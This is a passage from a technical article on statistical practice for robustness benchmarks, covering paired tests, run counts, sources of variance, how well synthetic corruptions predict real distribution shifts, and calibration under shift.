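With five runs, a 2-point lead is four standard errors when the claim is about the recipe on the tested corruption types, but less than two when it is about the recipe on new types. Using ten times as many runs barely changes the last row, but adding corruption types would change it more. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares networks with and without memory on grid maps, similarly concludes that claims beyond its tested maps need more maps rather than more seeds.

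### Why overlapping boxes prove nothing

Suppose two networks have these accuracies on five corruption types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 62% | 52% | 42% | 32% |
| B − A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we exclude the median when computing the quartiles, A's box runs from 35% to 65% and B's from 37% to 67%. The boxes almost coincide, even though B scores higher every time. A t-test that treats the ten scores as unrelated has the same flaw as the notches on a box plot. It compares the 2-point gap with a standard error of 10 points and gives p = 0.85.

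A paired comparison uses only the bottom row. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how many corruption types favour each network. If each type were equally likely to favour either network, the chance that all five would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, or about 0.06. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with five types, however large the gaps, so five wins out of five just miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With six types, six wins give a p-value of 0.03, which is below the threshold.

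Tests that use the sizes of the differences can be more sensitive. If B led by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 points, a paired t-test would give p = 0.003. But the test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to confirm that.

Both tests also assume that the five results are independent. Three of the five corruption types might be Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. A network that handles one of these well usually handles the others well, so winning on all three may be little more evidence than winning on one. In the extreme case, the five types give only three independent results, and winning on all five gives a p-value of 0.25.

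More generally, if the results for different types have an average correlation of ρ, averaging K of them is only as precise as averaging

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 types and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.9. Even an endless list of equally similar types would be worth no more than 1/0.3, or 3.3.

On ImageNet-C, a method that wins on 12 of the 15 main corruption types gets p = 0.035 in a sign test, but if we count each of the four groups of types once, even a method that wins in all four gets p = 0.125. The 75 combinations of type and severity are even less independent, because neighbouring severities apply the same kind of damage to the same photographs. Listing the differences by type and group is safer than attaching a p-value to the number of wins.

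Winning on every corruption type is weak evidence that a training recipe is better if each method was trained only once, since one lucky run can win on every type. The sample size for a claim about recipes is the number of training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, applies this rule and points out that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

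### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the gain and the spread between runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain that really exists, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²,

where *n* is the number of runs per method, σ the standard deviation across runs and Δ the gain. The constants come from the bell curve.

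For ResNet-50 under the strongest pixelation, σ is about 2.4 points, so detecting a 3-point gain takes about 10 runs per method, or 11 allowing for the need to estimate σ. Under brightness, where σ is 0.3, the formula gives less than one run per method, so two are enough, and two is the minimum for measuring any spread. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a 1-point gain under pixelation would take about 90 per method.

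*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that fix software bugs, where each run is a new attempt at the same 500 tasks without retraining the model. With the paper's typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs per system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

Too few runs can easily miss a large effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) first compared its method with each baseline on five seeds and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. A simulation based on those seeds suggested that if the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as high, five seeds would detect the difference only 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and 15 seeds 84%. With 15 seeds, the real test gave p < 0.002 against every baseline.

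To use the formula, a tester needs σ, usually from a small pilot experiment. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach with 1,000 trained copies of a small CIFAR-10 network. They drew pilots of five runs per method, calculated how many runs a full experiment needed, and then drew that many new runs. Two thirds of the pilots gave too low a number, and the full experiments had a power of only 60% to 66% instead of 80%. An estimate of σ from a few runs is more often too low than too high. The network also performed very poorly with a minority of seeds, and a sample of ten runs includes none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time. Using the upper end of a confidence range for σ raised the power to 78–80% but required more runs.

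Giving both methods the same seeds can make a comparison more precise, but only if the seeds affect both in the same way. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that matching seeds doesn't make runs identical when the training images differ. In another experiment analysed by Knopov and Shvai, scores from two methods had almost the same correlation with matching seeds (0.878) as with different ones (0.876).

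Failing to find a difference between two methods is not evidence that they are equal. To support equality, the tester chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin of zero. Knopov and Shvai applied this test to two methods with two runs each, using a margin of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, but the interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, too wide to support equality. With two runs each, even identical methods would have passed only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would have required around 12 runs per method.

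### A 12% gain that reversed

*Collapse, Not Invariance* (Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single seed can be. The study tested detectors of computer-generated speech, which often fail on recordings from unfamiliar speech generators. Researchers try to prevent this by adding terms to the training objective. The study compared seven such changes with ordinary training, using three seeds each and five collections of recordings. The score is the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when it accepts the same share of fake recordings as it rejects of real ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

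With the first seed, adding an extra term called MSE reduced the average error by 12%, from 0.349 to 0.307. With the second seed, the error with MSE was 0.575, the worst of all 24 runs. The term had so little weight that the method was almost identical to ordinary training, so the reversal mostly shows how much the seed alone can change the result.

Depending on the collection of recordings, the typical standard deviation across seeds was between 0.064 and 0.117, while the standard deviation of the eight methods' averages was between 0.013 and 0.056. Each average covers three seeds, so a fairer comparison divides the spread across seeds by √3, which gives 0.037 to 0.068. Chance could therefore explain most or all of the differences between methods.

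No method beat ordinary training on all three seeds. Three methods did worse on every seed, but a method as good as ordinary training would do so by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence against any one of them. The three runs of ordinary training had almost the same average error, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so someone who repeated only the baseline would have underestimated how much results can vary between seeds.

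The scores also don't follow a bell curve. In four of the 24 runs, the network collapsed and gave almost the same output for every recording. When training sometimes fails completely, the average and standard deviation describe the results poorly, and the formula for how many runs are needed becomes unreliable. In that case, the share of failed runs is worth reporting separately, although estimating it takes many runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-point difference in average success takes 11 seeds, but detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all takes 93.

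### Sources of variation beyond the seed

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied where this variation comes from, using five tasks that included image classification, image segmentation and text classification. For each source of randomness, they trained a model 200 times and varied only that source.

The largest source of variance was the choice of examples for training and testing. Random starting weights usually produced less than half as much. The search for hyperparameters (settings researchers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step) produced about as much variance on average as the starting weights. A study that repeats runs with only a different seed for the starting weights therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

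More runs don't fix this if they all share the same hyperparameters. A lucky choice helps every run, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of an average over *k* runs is

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k.

If runs each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², so adding runs eventually stops helping, just as adding similar corruption types does. In one set of experiments, 100 runs that varied only the starting weights were at best about as informative as two complete repetitions with a new hyperparameter search each time. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was more informative on most tasks, equivalent to between two and 100 complete repetitions. This took 21 hours of computing for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when the hyperparameter search was repeated each time.

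In Yuan and Zobel's 2025 study, seeds mattered far more than the test data, which seems to contradict what Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021. But Yuan and Zobel resampled only the test items, while Bouthillier and colleagues also changed the training data, and some of Yuan and Zobel's models trained very unstably. Neither study used corrupted inputs. The seed can matter much more under corruption than on clean images, so the 2021 ranking of sources of variation may not hold in tests across corruption severities.

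Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a different way to decide whether method A is better than method B. They estimate the probability that one run of A beats one run of B as the share of paired runs that A wins, then bootstrap the pairs to get a confidence interval. The result is statistically significant if the interval's lower end is above 50%, and they call it meaningful if the upper end is also above 75%.

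In simulations, comparing one run of each method gave a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The rule, with 50 runs per method, gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30%. The recommended minimum is 29 pairs of runs, which keeps the risk of failing to detect a 75% win rate to 5%.

The probability of winning is easy to interpret for someone who will train only one network. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.4 points, a method that is 3 points better on average wins about 81% of the time. But the 75% threshold is based on the size of a gain relative to the noise, not on its practical value. If scores follow a bell curve, a method wins 75% of the time when its average gain is 0.95 standard deviations. That is 2.3 points under pixelation but less than 0.3 under brightness, which few users would notice. The rule also lets smaller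 gains pass, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 75%. For example, a method that wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, passes because its interval runs from roughly 52% to 86%.

### Many comparisons and late choices

A severity sweep involves many comparisons, so some differences may appear significant by chance. If two methods are equally good and a tester compares them on 15 independent corruption types at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Over 75 conditions, the tester should expect nearly four false alarms. Correlation between conditions changes the chance of at least one false alarm but not the expected number.

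Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm. The tester orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A sign test on nine pairs of runs can't give a p-value below 0.0039, which is above 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so a method could win all nine pairs on one corruption type and still fail. The tester therefore needs at least ten pairs. A looser alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It suits an exploratory search through 75 conditions better than a main claim.

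A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison made. Five severities and three scores (accuracy, ECE and the Brier score) give a method 15 ways to win. Someone who picks the most favourable result afterwards and reports it as the only test has the same problem as someone who runs 15 tests without correction. The remedy is to choose the main score and severity range before the final test, perhaps using the development corruptions of ImageNet-C, and to label everything else as exploratory.

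Choosing the best seed has a similar effect. Hagmann and colleagues note that the paper that introduced their summariser reported the best of ten training runs. If scores under pixelation follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 3.7 points above the mean. A researcher who compared that best run with an average run of the same recipe would therefore find a gain larger than the 3 points in the earlier example. Yuan and Zobel, like Picard, suspect that some researchers pick lucky seeds.

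Testers can measure how often their analysis finds a false difference by comparing a method with itself. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this in a study of language models that train on their own answers. They tested an unchanged model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem, and it appeared to lose nine problems and gain six. They also found that one such comparison is not enough, because a stricter rule for counting newly solved problems gave no false gains in the first comparison but wrongly counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model. In a severity sweep, a tester with ten runs of one recipe could split them into two groups of five in 126 ways, treat the groups as different methods, and count how often the analysis finds one better.

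### When the curves cross

Sometimes each method is better at different severities. Suppose two methods have these accuracies, averaged over corruption types and runs:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 75% | 55% | 30% | 67% |
| B | 86% | 82% | 76% | 62% | 44% | 70% |
| B − A | −4 | −3 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 3 |

B has the better average only because the average gives every severity equal weight. If 70% of a user's images resemble severity 1, 20% severity 2 and 10% severity 3, A gets 87.5% right and B 84.2%, so A is better for that user.

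A crossing is an interaction between method and severity. Hagmann and colleagues test for such interactions by letting the difference between two systems change in a straight line with a property of the input. For the numbers above, the best-fitting line is

B − A = −10.8 + 4.6 × severity,

which crosses zero at about 2.3. Severity levels are unevenly spaced, so this position has no physical meaning, but the slope is a useful summary. A tester can calculate it separately for each pair of runs and check whether it is consistently positive.

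A positive slope shows that B's relative performance improves with severity, but not that the curves cross, since B could be ahead throughout. The curves of two equally good methods will also often cross by chance. To establish a crossing, a tester needs enough runs at both ends to show that A is clearly ahead at low severity and B at high severity. Crossings can also differ between corruption types. If B overtakes A early under noise and never under blur, the averaged curves can cross at a severity where neither the noise curves nor the blur curves do.

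## Whether corruption tests predict behaviour under real shifts

Few people need to classify photographs that a computer has pixelated. Many need a model that copes with fog, a new camera or another hospital's scanner. The argument from a severity sweep to such uses has three steps:

1. Under synthetic corruption, method B degrades more gracefully than method A.
2. Real shifts affect the two methods in much the same way as synthetic corruption does.
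3. Therefore B will also degrade more gracefully in use.

Repeated runs and paired comparisons can establish that one method is better than another in a corruption sweep, but not that real shifts have similar effects. Testing that requires unaltered images. The corrupted images don't have to look realistic, as long as the methods that do well on them also do well on the unaltered ones.

### Natural shifts of ImageNet

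In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic tests included 38 types of corruption. The natural tests used unaltered images, such as video frames, ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual poses, and ImageNetV2's newly collected photographs.

Like relative corruption error, their main measure separates robustness from accuracy on clean images. They define effective robustness as

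ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy),

where β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from the clean accuracy, according to a curve fitted to 78 models with no special robustness training. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted images, a model that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

A method can raise effective robustness and still not be useful, because it can also lower accuracy on the shifted data. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the training lowered ResNet-50 models' accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

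Effective robustness to corruption barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for their other natural shifts. A few corruption types, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training on them gave no substantial robustness to new datasets. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several shifts, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

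This is good evidence against using an average corruption score as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence against using synthetic fog to predict performance in real fog, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, not foggy ones. A high correlation was also unlikely because even the best of the accurate models were only about 2 points above the fitted curve, which left few real differences to predict.

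A network trained on synthetically altered images was a clear exception, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the art and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

### Training that resembles the test

Improvements may not carry over even from one set of synthetic corruptions to another. Many robust models score well because of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on the test's own corruption types, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, 2021) show that excluding them is not enough. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur without having been trained on it.

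One study measured how closely image corruptions resemble data augmentations by recording how each changes the features a network computes from an image. The measure was the distance in these features between a corruption type and the closest augmented example. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance was associated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C.

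They also built a new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten least similar of 30 candidate corruptions. They set its severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on it (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation method reduced that error by, averaged over corruption types and severities. The first four rows are also averaged over five runs, while the last three are for single networks that other teams trained.

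| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain from augmentation is smaller on the new benchmark than on the standard one. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, ties with AugMix on the standard benchmark, but its gain on the new one is only an eighth as large. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

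Mintun and colleagues did not test real corruptions, but they suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions should carry over to real ones that resemble them, and probably not to other kinds. They also warn that ImageNet-C's extra corruption types, which are set aside for development, are too similar to the main 15 to reveal overfitting to the benchmark.

### The case for synthetic tests

Synthetic tests have several advantages over collections of real photographs. The tester chooses the strength of the corruption, reuses the clean images' labels, and can compare each corrupted image with its original. If a network recognises a cat until the tester adds blur, the blur caused the mistake. When accuracy falls on ImageNetV2, the cause could be lighting, composition or the choice of objects, and testers can't vary the strength of the shift to find out. Photographs taken in real fog may also show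 different places and seasons, which makes the effect of the fog hard to isolate.

Some studies also find that results on synthetic corruptions agree with results on real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested the models on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the correlations across models.

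| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow is the best predictor in the table, even though it looks different from real snow. Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to which real condition it stands for. The low figure for brightness is expected because the standard brightness corruption lightens pictures, while night darkens them.

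Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. But they correlate raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues adjust for performance on clean images. A better model tends to score higher on every test, so part of the 0.76 correlation may reflect general quality rather than robustness to weather. The study also used only one severity, so it doesn't show whether models that decline gradually as synthetic snow gets heavier also do so in real snow.

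### Clean accuracy as a predictor

If general quality explains much of the agreement, clean accuracy alone might predict performance under real shifts. Miller and colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They converted each model's clean and shifted accuracy with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, then plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy. The models often lie close to a straight line on this scale. The table gives R², the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

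| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs of the same classes (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
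| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Longer training, more data of the same kind, or different settings moved CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it. There was no clear line for the breast tissue slides from a new hospital.

A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

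probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(clean accuracy),

and the error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The random movement hardly matters because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the classifier's boundary, so it pushes few points across. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy drops to about 88%, and one with 99% drops to about 95%. Both lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

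The linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy can fail if the data vary more in some directions than in others. Gaussian noise adds equal variation in every direction, so it most harms classifiers that rely on directions in which the clean data vary little. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under noise. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and the R² of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

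The way researchers collect a test set can also make the relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

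In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 networks by quantities computed from ordinary data, such as how fast training error rises when the weights change slightly. Quantities that predict the gap between training accuracy and clean test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap under corruption. This does not contradict the straight lines, because it concerns the size of the drop in accuracy rather than accuracy itself.

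Where clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift along a straight line, a severity sweep adds little information about accuracy. The sweep is most informative about models that deviate from the line, but a model that deviates under Gaussian noise won't necessarily deviate at a new hospital. None of these lines measures calibration.

### Newer architectures

The photograph tests of the 2019 benchmark used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families. These included the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, both newer designs that use no convolutions. These two were among the best calibrated on clean images. On ImageNet-C, calibration error still rose with severity,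 but more slowly for these two than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling.

Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under shift. The architectures that were best calibrated on clean images were also best calibrated on several shifted sets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. The 2019 benchmark had found that improvements on clean data often don't carry over, but it compared methods applied to the same network. Both findings can be true because temperature scaling can correct almost any network's average confidence on clean images without changing how the network responds to blur, whereas a different architecture may respond differently.

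Minderer and colleagues also found that more pretraining data did not improve calibration. For one network, ECE on clean images was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3, 12.8 and 300 million images. They measured ECE with 100 equal-sized bins and 40,000 test images. With that setup, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.009 if its confidences were near 95% and 0.02 if they were near 50%. Much of the measured error may therefore be noise, which would hide small improvements.

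CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, appeared well calibrated for its accuracy in one set of tests when used without further training. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites later work that found it miscalibrated when used this way, so a good result on one set of tests may not show that a pretrained model is well calibrated in general.

### Calibration under eight real shifts

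The broadest test of calibration methods on real shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They used eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, animals | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Entity30, objects and animals | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| CameLyon, breast tissue | 2 | Hospital and staining |
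| CXR, chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| RETINA, eye disease | 5 | Equipment, country, frequency of disease |
| EMBED, mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| iCam, wildlife | 182 | Camera location, frequency of species |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs to drawings, paintings and clip art; class frequencies |

Four of the tasks therefore include a label shift, which a corruption sweep never does.

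The researchers trained 420 models. For each task, they trained six architectures from random starting weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The researchers trained each architecture and foundation model with each of five objectives: the standard one, label smoothing (which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one), entropy regularisation (which rewards spread-out probabilities), those last two combined, and focal loss (which gives less weight to easy examples).

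Roschewitz and colleagues then compared ten ways of adjusting the probabilities after training. These included temperature scaling, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, and an energy-based method (EBS) that gives each image its own temperature. EBS had done very well on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, but besides ordinary calibration images it used photographs of textures that belong to none of the classes. The researchers gave the other methods the same textures, labelled as equally likely to be any class and amounting to about 10% of the ordinary calibration set.

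With the textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as EBS under shift, so most of EBS's advantage seems to come from the extra images rather than its more elaborate formula. Another add-on designed for shifted data adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image's features are. It helped on mammograms, made some methods worse on breast tissue and did little on many of the other tasks. These results don't show that the corruption benchmarks ranked the methods wrongly, because temperature scaling with textures might have matched EBS on those benchmarks too.

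The textures helped under shift on all eight tasks, even the medical ones, but on several tasks they worsened calibration on ordinary data. With temperature scaling, this happens because confident predictions on textures incur a large penalty, which raises the fitted temperature. The same temperature applies to every image, so confidence falls on ordinary images too.

For models trained from scratch and not adjusted afterwards, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After adjustment, no training objective consistently beat the standard one.

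Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift whichever adjustment the researchers used. A Vision Transformer fine-tuned from a pretrained model was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size can't explain the advantage. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Minderer and colleagues found about pretraining. Their figures, from clean ImageNet, compare different amounts of pretraining, while Roschewitz and colleagues compare pretraining with none, mostly on smaller datasets and under shift.

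Ensembles helped, as in the 2019 benchmark. Averaging three models improved calibration under shift with every adjustment method. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging worked better under shift than scaling the average, but it was worse on ordinary data for five tasks. Adding the textures often made results worse for ensembles, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and a higher temperature then lowers it too far. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

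Each point in the study's main charts is an average over six architectures, or over four or five foundation models. Where a task has several shifted test sets, such as the six for mammograms, the charts combine those too. The study has 420 models, one for each combination of task, network and training objective, so it contains no repeated runs.

To test for significance, the researchers ran a Friedman test on the models trained from scratch. This test ranks the combinations of training objective and adjustment method within each pair of architecture and task, then checks whether some combinations rank consistently higher. They then used the Nemenyi test to compare the combinations two at a time. The methods with textures differed significantly from those without, but not from one another.

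These tests use 48 pairs of architecture and task, but the six pairs from each task share the same images and shift, so for claims about new tasks the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 48. About 50 combinations also produce more than 1,200 pairwise comparisons. The Nemenyi test corrects for false positives across all of them, so it can easily miss modest differences, such as one between EBS and temperature scaling with textures. The tests don't cover the foundation models or the ensembles.

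### Calibration fitted on corrupted images

A tester can also use synthetic corruption to adjust a model's confidence in advance. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) pixelated their calibration images at five severities and also kept a clean set. In the pooled version of their method, they fitted one temperature to all six sets. In the matched version, they fitted a temperature to each set, measured the model's average confidence on unlabelled images from the new source, and used the temperature from the set with the closest average confidence. A sample of 100 new images was enough to find the match.

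They then tested on corruption types other than pixelation. Under strong corruption, both versions had a lower average ECE across these types than ordinary temperature scaling. In the summary, they claim the best results at every severity, but they later acknowledge that pooling worsened calibration under mild corruption. Matching avoids this problem by choosing a lower temperature for mild corruption. Using another corruption in place of pixelation made little difference.

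Results on shifts other than corruption were mixed. The table gives ECE in percentage points. The last two rows average over shifts and over training methods, not over runs.

| Test data | No adjustment | Fitted on clean images | Pooled | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 22.3 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| Office-Home, 12 shifts between image styles | 14.0 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
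| VisDA, computer renderings to photographs, six training methods | 22.8 | 23.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

The matched version clearly helps on drawings but is slightly worse than no adjustment on Office-Home. The three adjustments differ too little on ImageNetV2 to rank them.

Matching relies on a given average confidence corresponding to the same accuracy under both kinds of shift. Suppose a model has 65% confidence and 50% accuracy on moderately pixelated images, but 65% confidence and 30% accuracy on drawings. The method applies the correction for the pixelated images to the drawings, which removes about 15 points of the 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The operator can't detect the remaining 20 points or so without labels for some of the drawings.

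Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, object that methods which simulate the new data in this way are of limited use when the shift is unknown. They instead remove fine detail from some of the training images, so that the network relies more on shapes. Because this can make the network underconfident on ordinary images, they also compute a calibration score on the unaltered images and remove the part of any training step that would worsen it. This protects calibration only approximately, and only on the training images.

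Their filter is essentially JPEG compression. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail using the standard JPEG tables. JPEG compression is also one of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark they test on, so part of any gain there may come from the kind of resemblance that Mintun and colleagues describe. Their result on breast tissue from new hospitals, where a variant of ECE fell by 40%, is better evidence that the method helps with real shifts.

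## What a report should contain

A report on a severity sweep should let readers separate differences between corruption types from differences between runs and from sampling error. Conferences already ask for some of the information this requires. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells authors in its 2026 checklist to state what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist's item on error bars doesn't cover how many values each bar summarises. NAACL, a language-processing conference, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*. Readers need to know both what the bars show and how many runs they summarise, because the same bar means something different with three runs than with thirty.

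### Four kinds of error bar

Suppose five runs of one recipe get 17, 18, 20, 22 and 23% of images right under pixelation at severity 5. The mean is 20%, and an author could draw any of these bars around it:

| Bar | Calculation | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Lowest to highest run | 17.0–23.0% |
| Standard deviation | Mean ± 2.55 points | 17.5–22.5% |
| Standard error | Mean ± 2.55/√5, or 1.14 points | 18.9–21.1% |
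| 95% confidence interval | Mean ± 2.78 standard errors | 16.8–23.2% |

The confidence interval is almost three times as long as the standard error bar, although both describe the same five runs. With more runs, the standard error and confidence interval shrink towards zero, the standard deviation settles near its true value, and the range can grow but not shrink.

The University of Edinburgh's course notes on error bars advise reporting the standard deviation for readers who will train a single network. A confidence interval for the difference is more useful for comparing two training recipes.

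*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) argues against plotting standard errors at all. A bar extending one standard error either side of the estimate has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. If the bars of two methods are equally long and just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when the bars show standard errors and 0.006 when they show 95% confidence intervals. Arawjo also found that AI companies often leave their bars unlabelled, or describe the resampling method without stating which kind of bar it produced.

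Doubling the standard error gives a good 95% interval only in large samples. With five runs, this interval covers the true mean about 88% of the time, because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The correct multiplier is 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. The usual formulas also give error bars that are far too short when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples, as Bowyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper on testing language models.

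A complete caption needs only a sentence or two. For the photograph charts in the 2019 benchmark, it would state what each box covers, where the whiskers end and how many trained models the results come from.

### Eight runs against one baseline

The number of runs matters for the baseline too, as a recent method for image networks shows. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose changing a network's first layer (S&D). Early in training, S&D identifies filters whose output changes little when noise and altered contrast damage the image. It keeps the most stable half, replaces the rest with rearranged copies of the stable filters, and freezes the layer for the rest of training.

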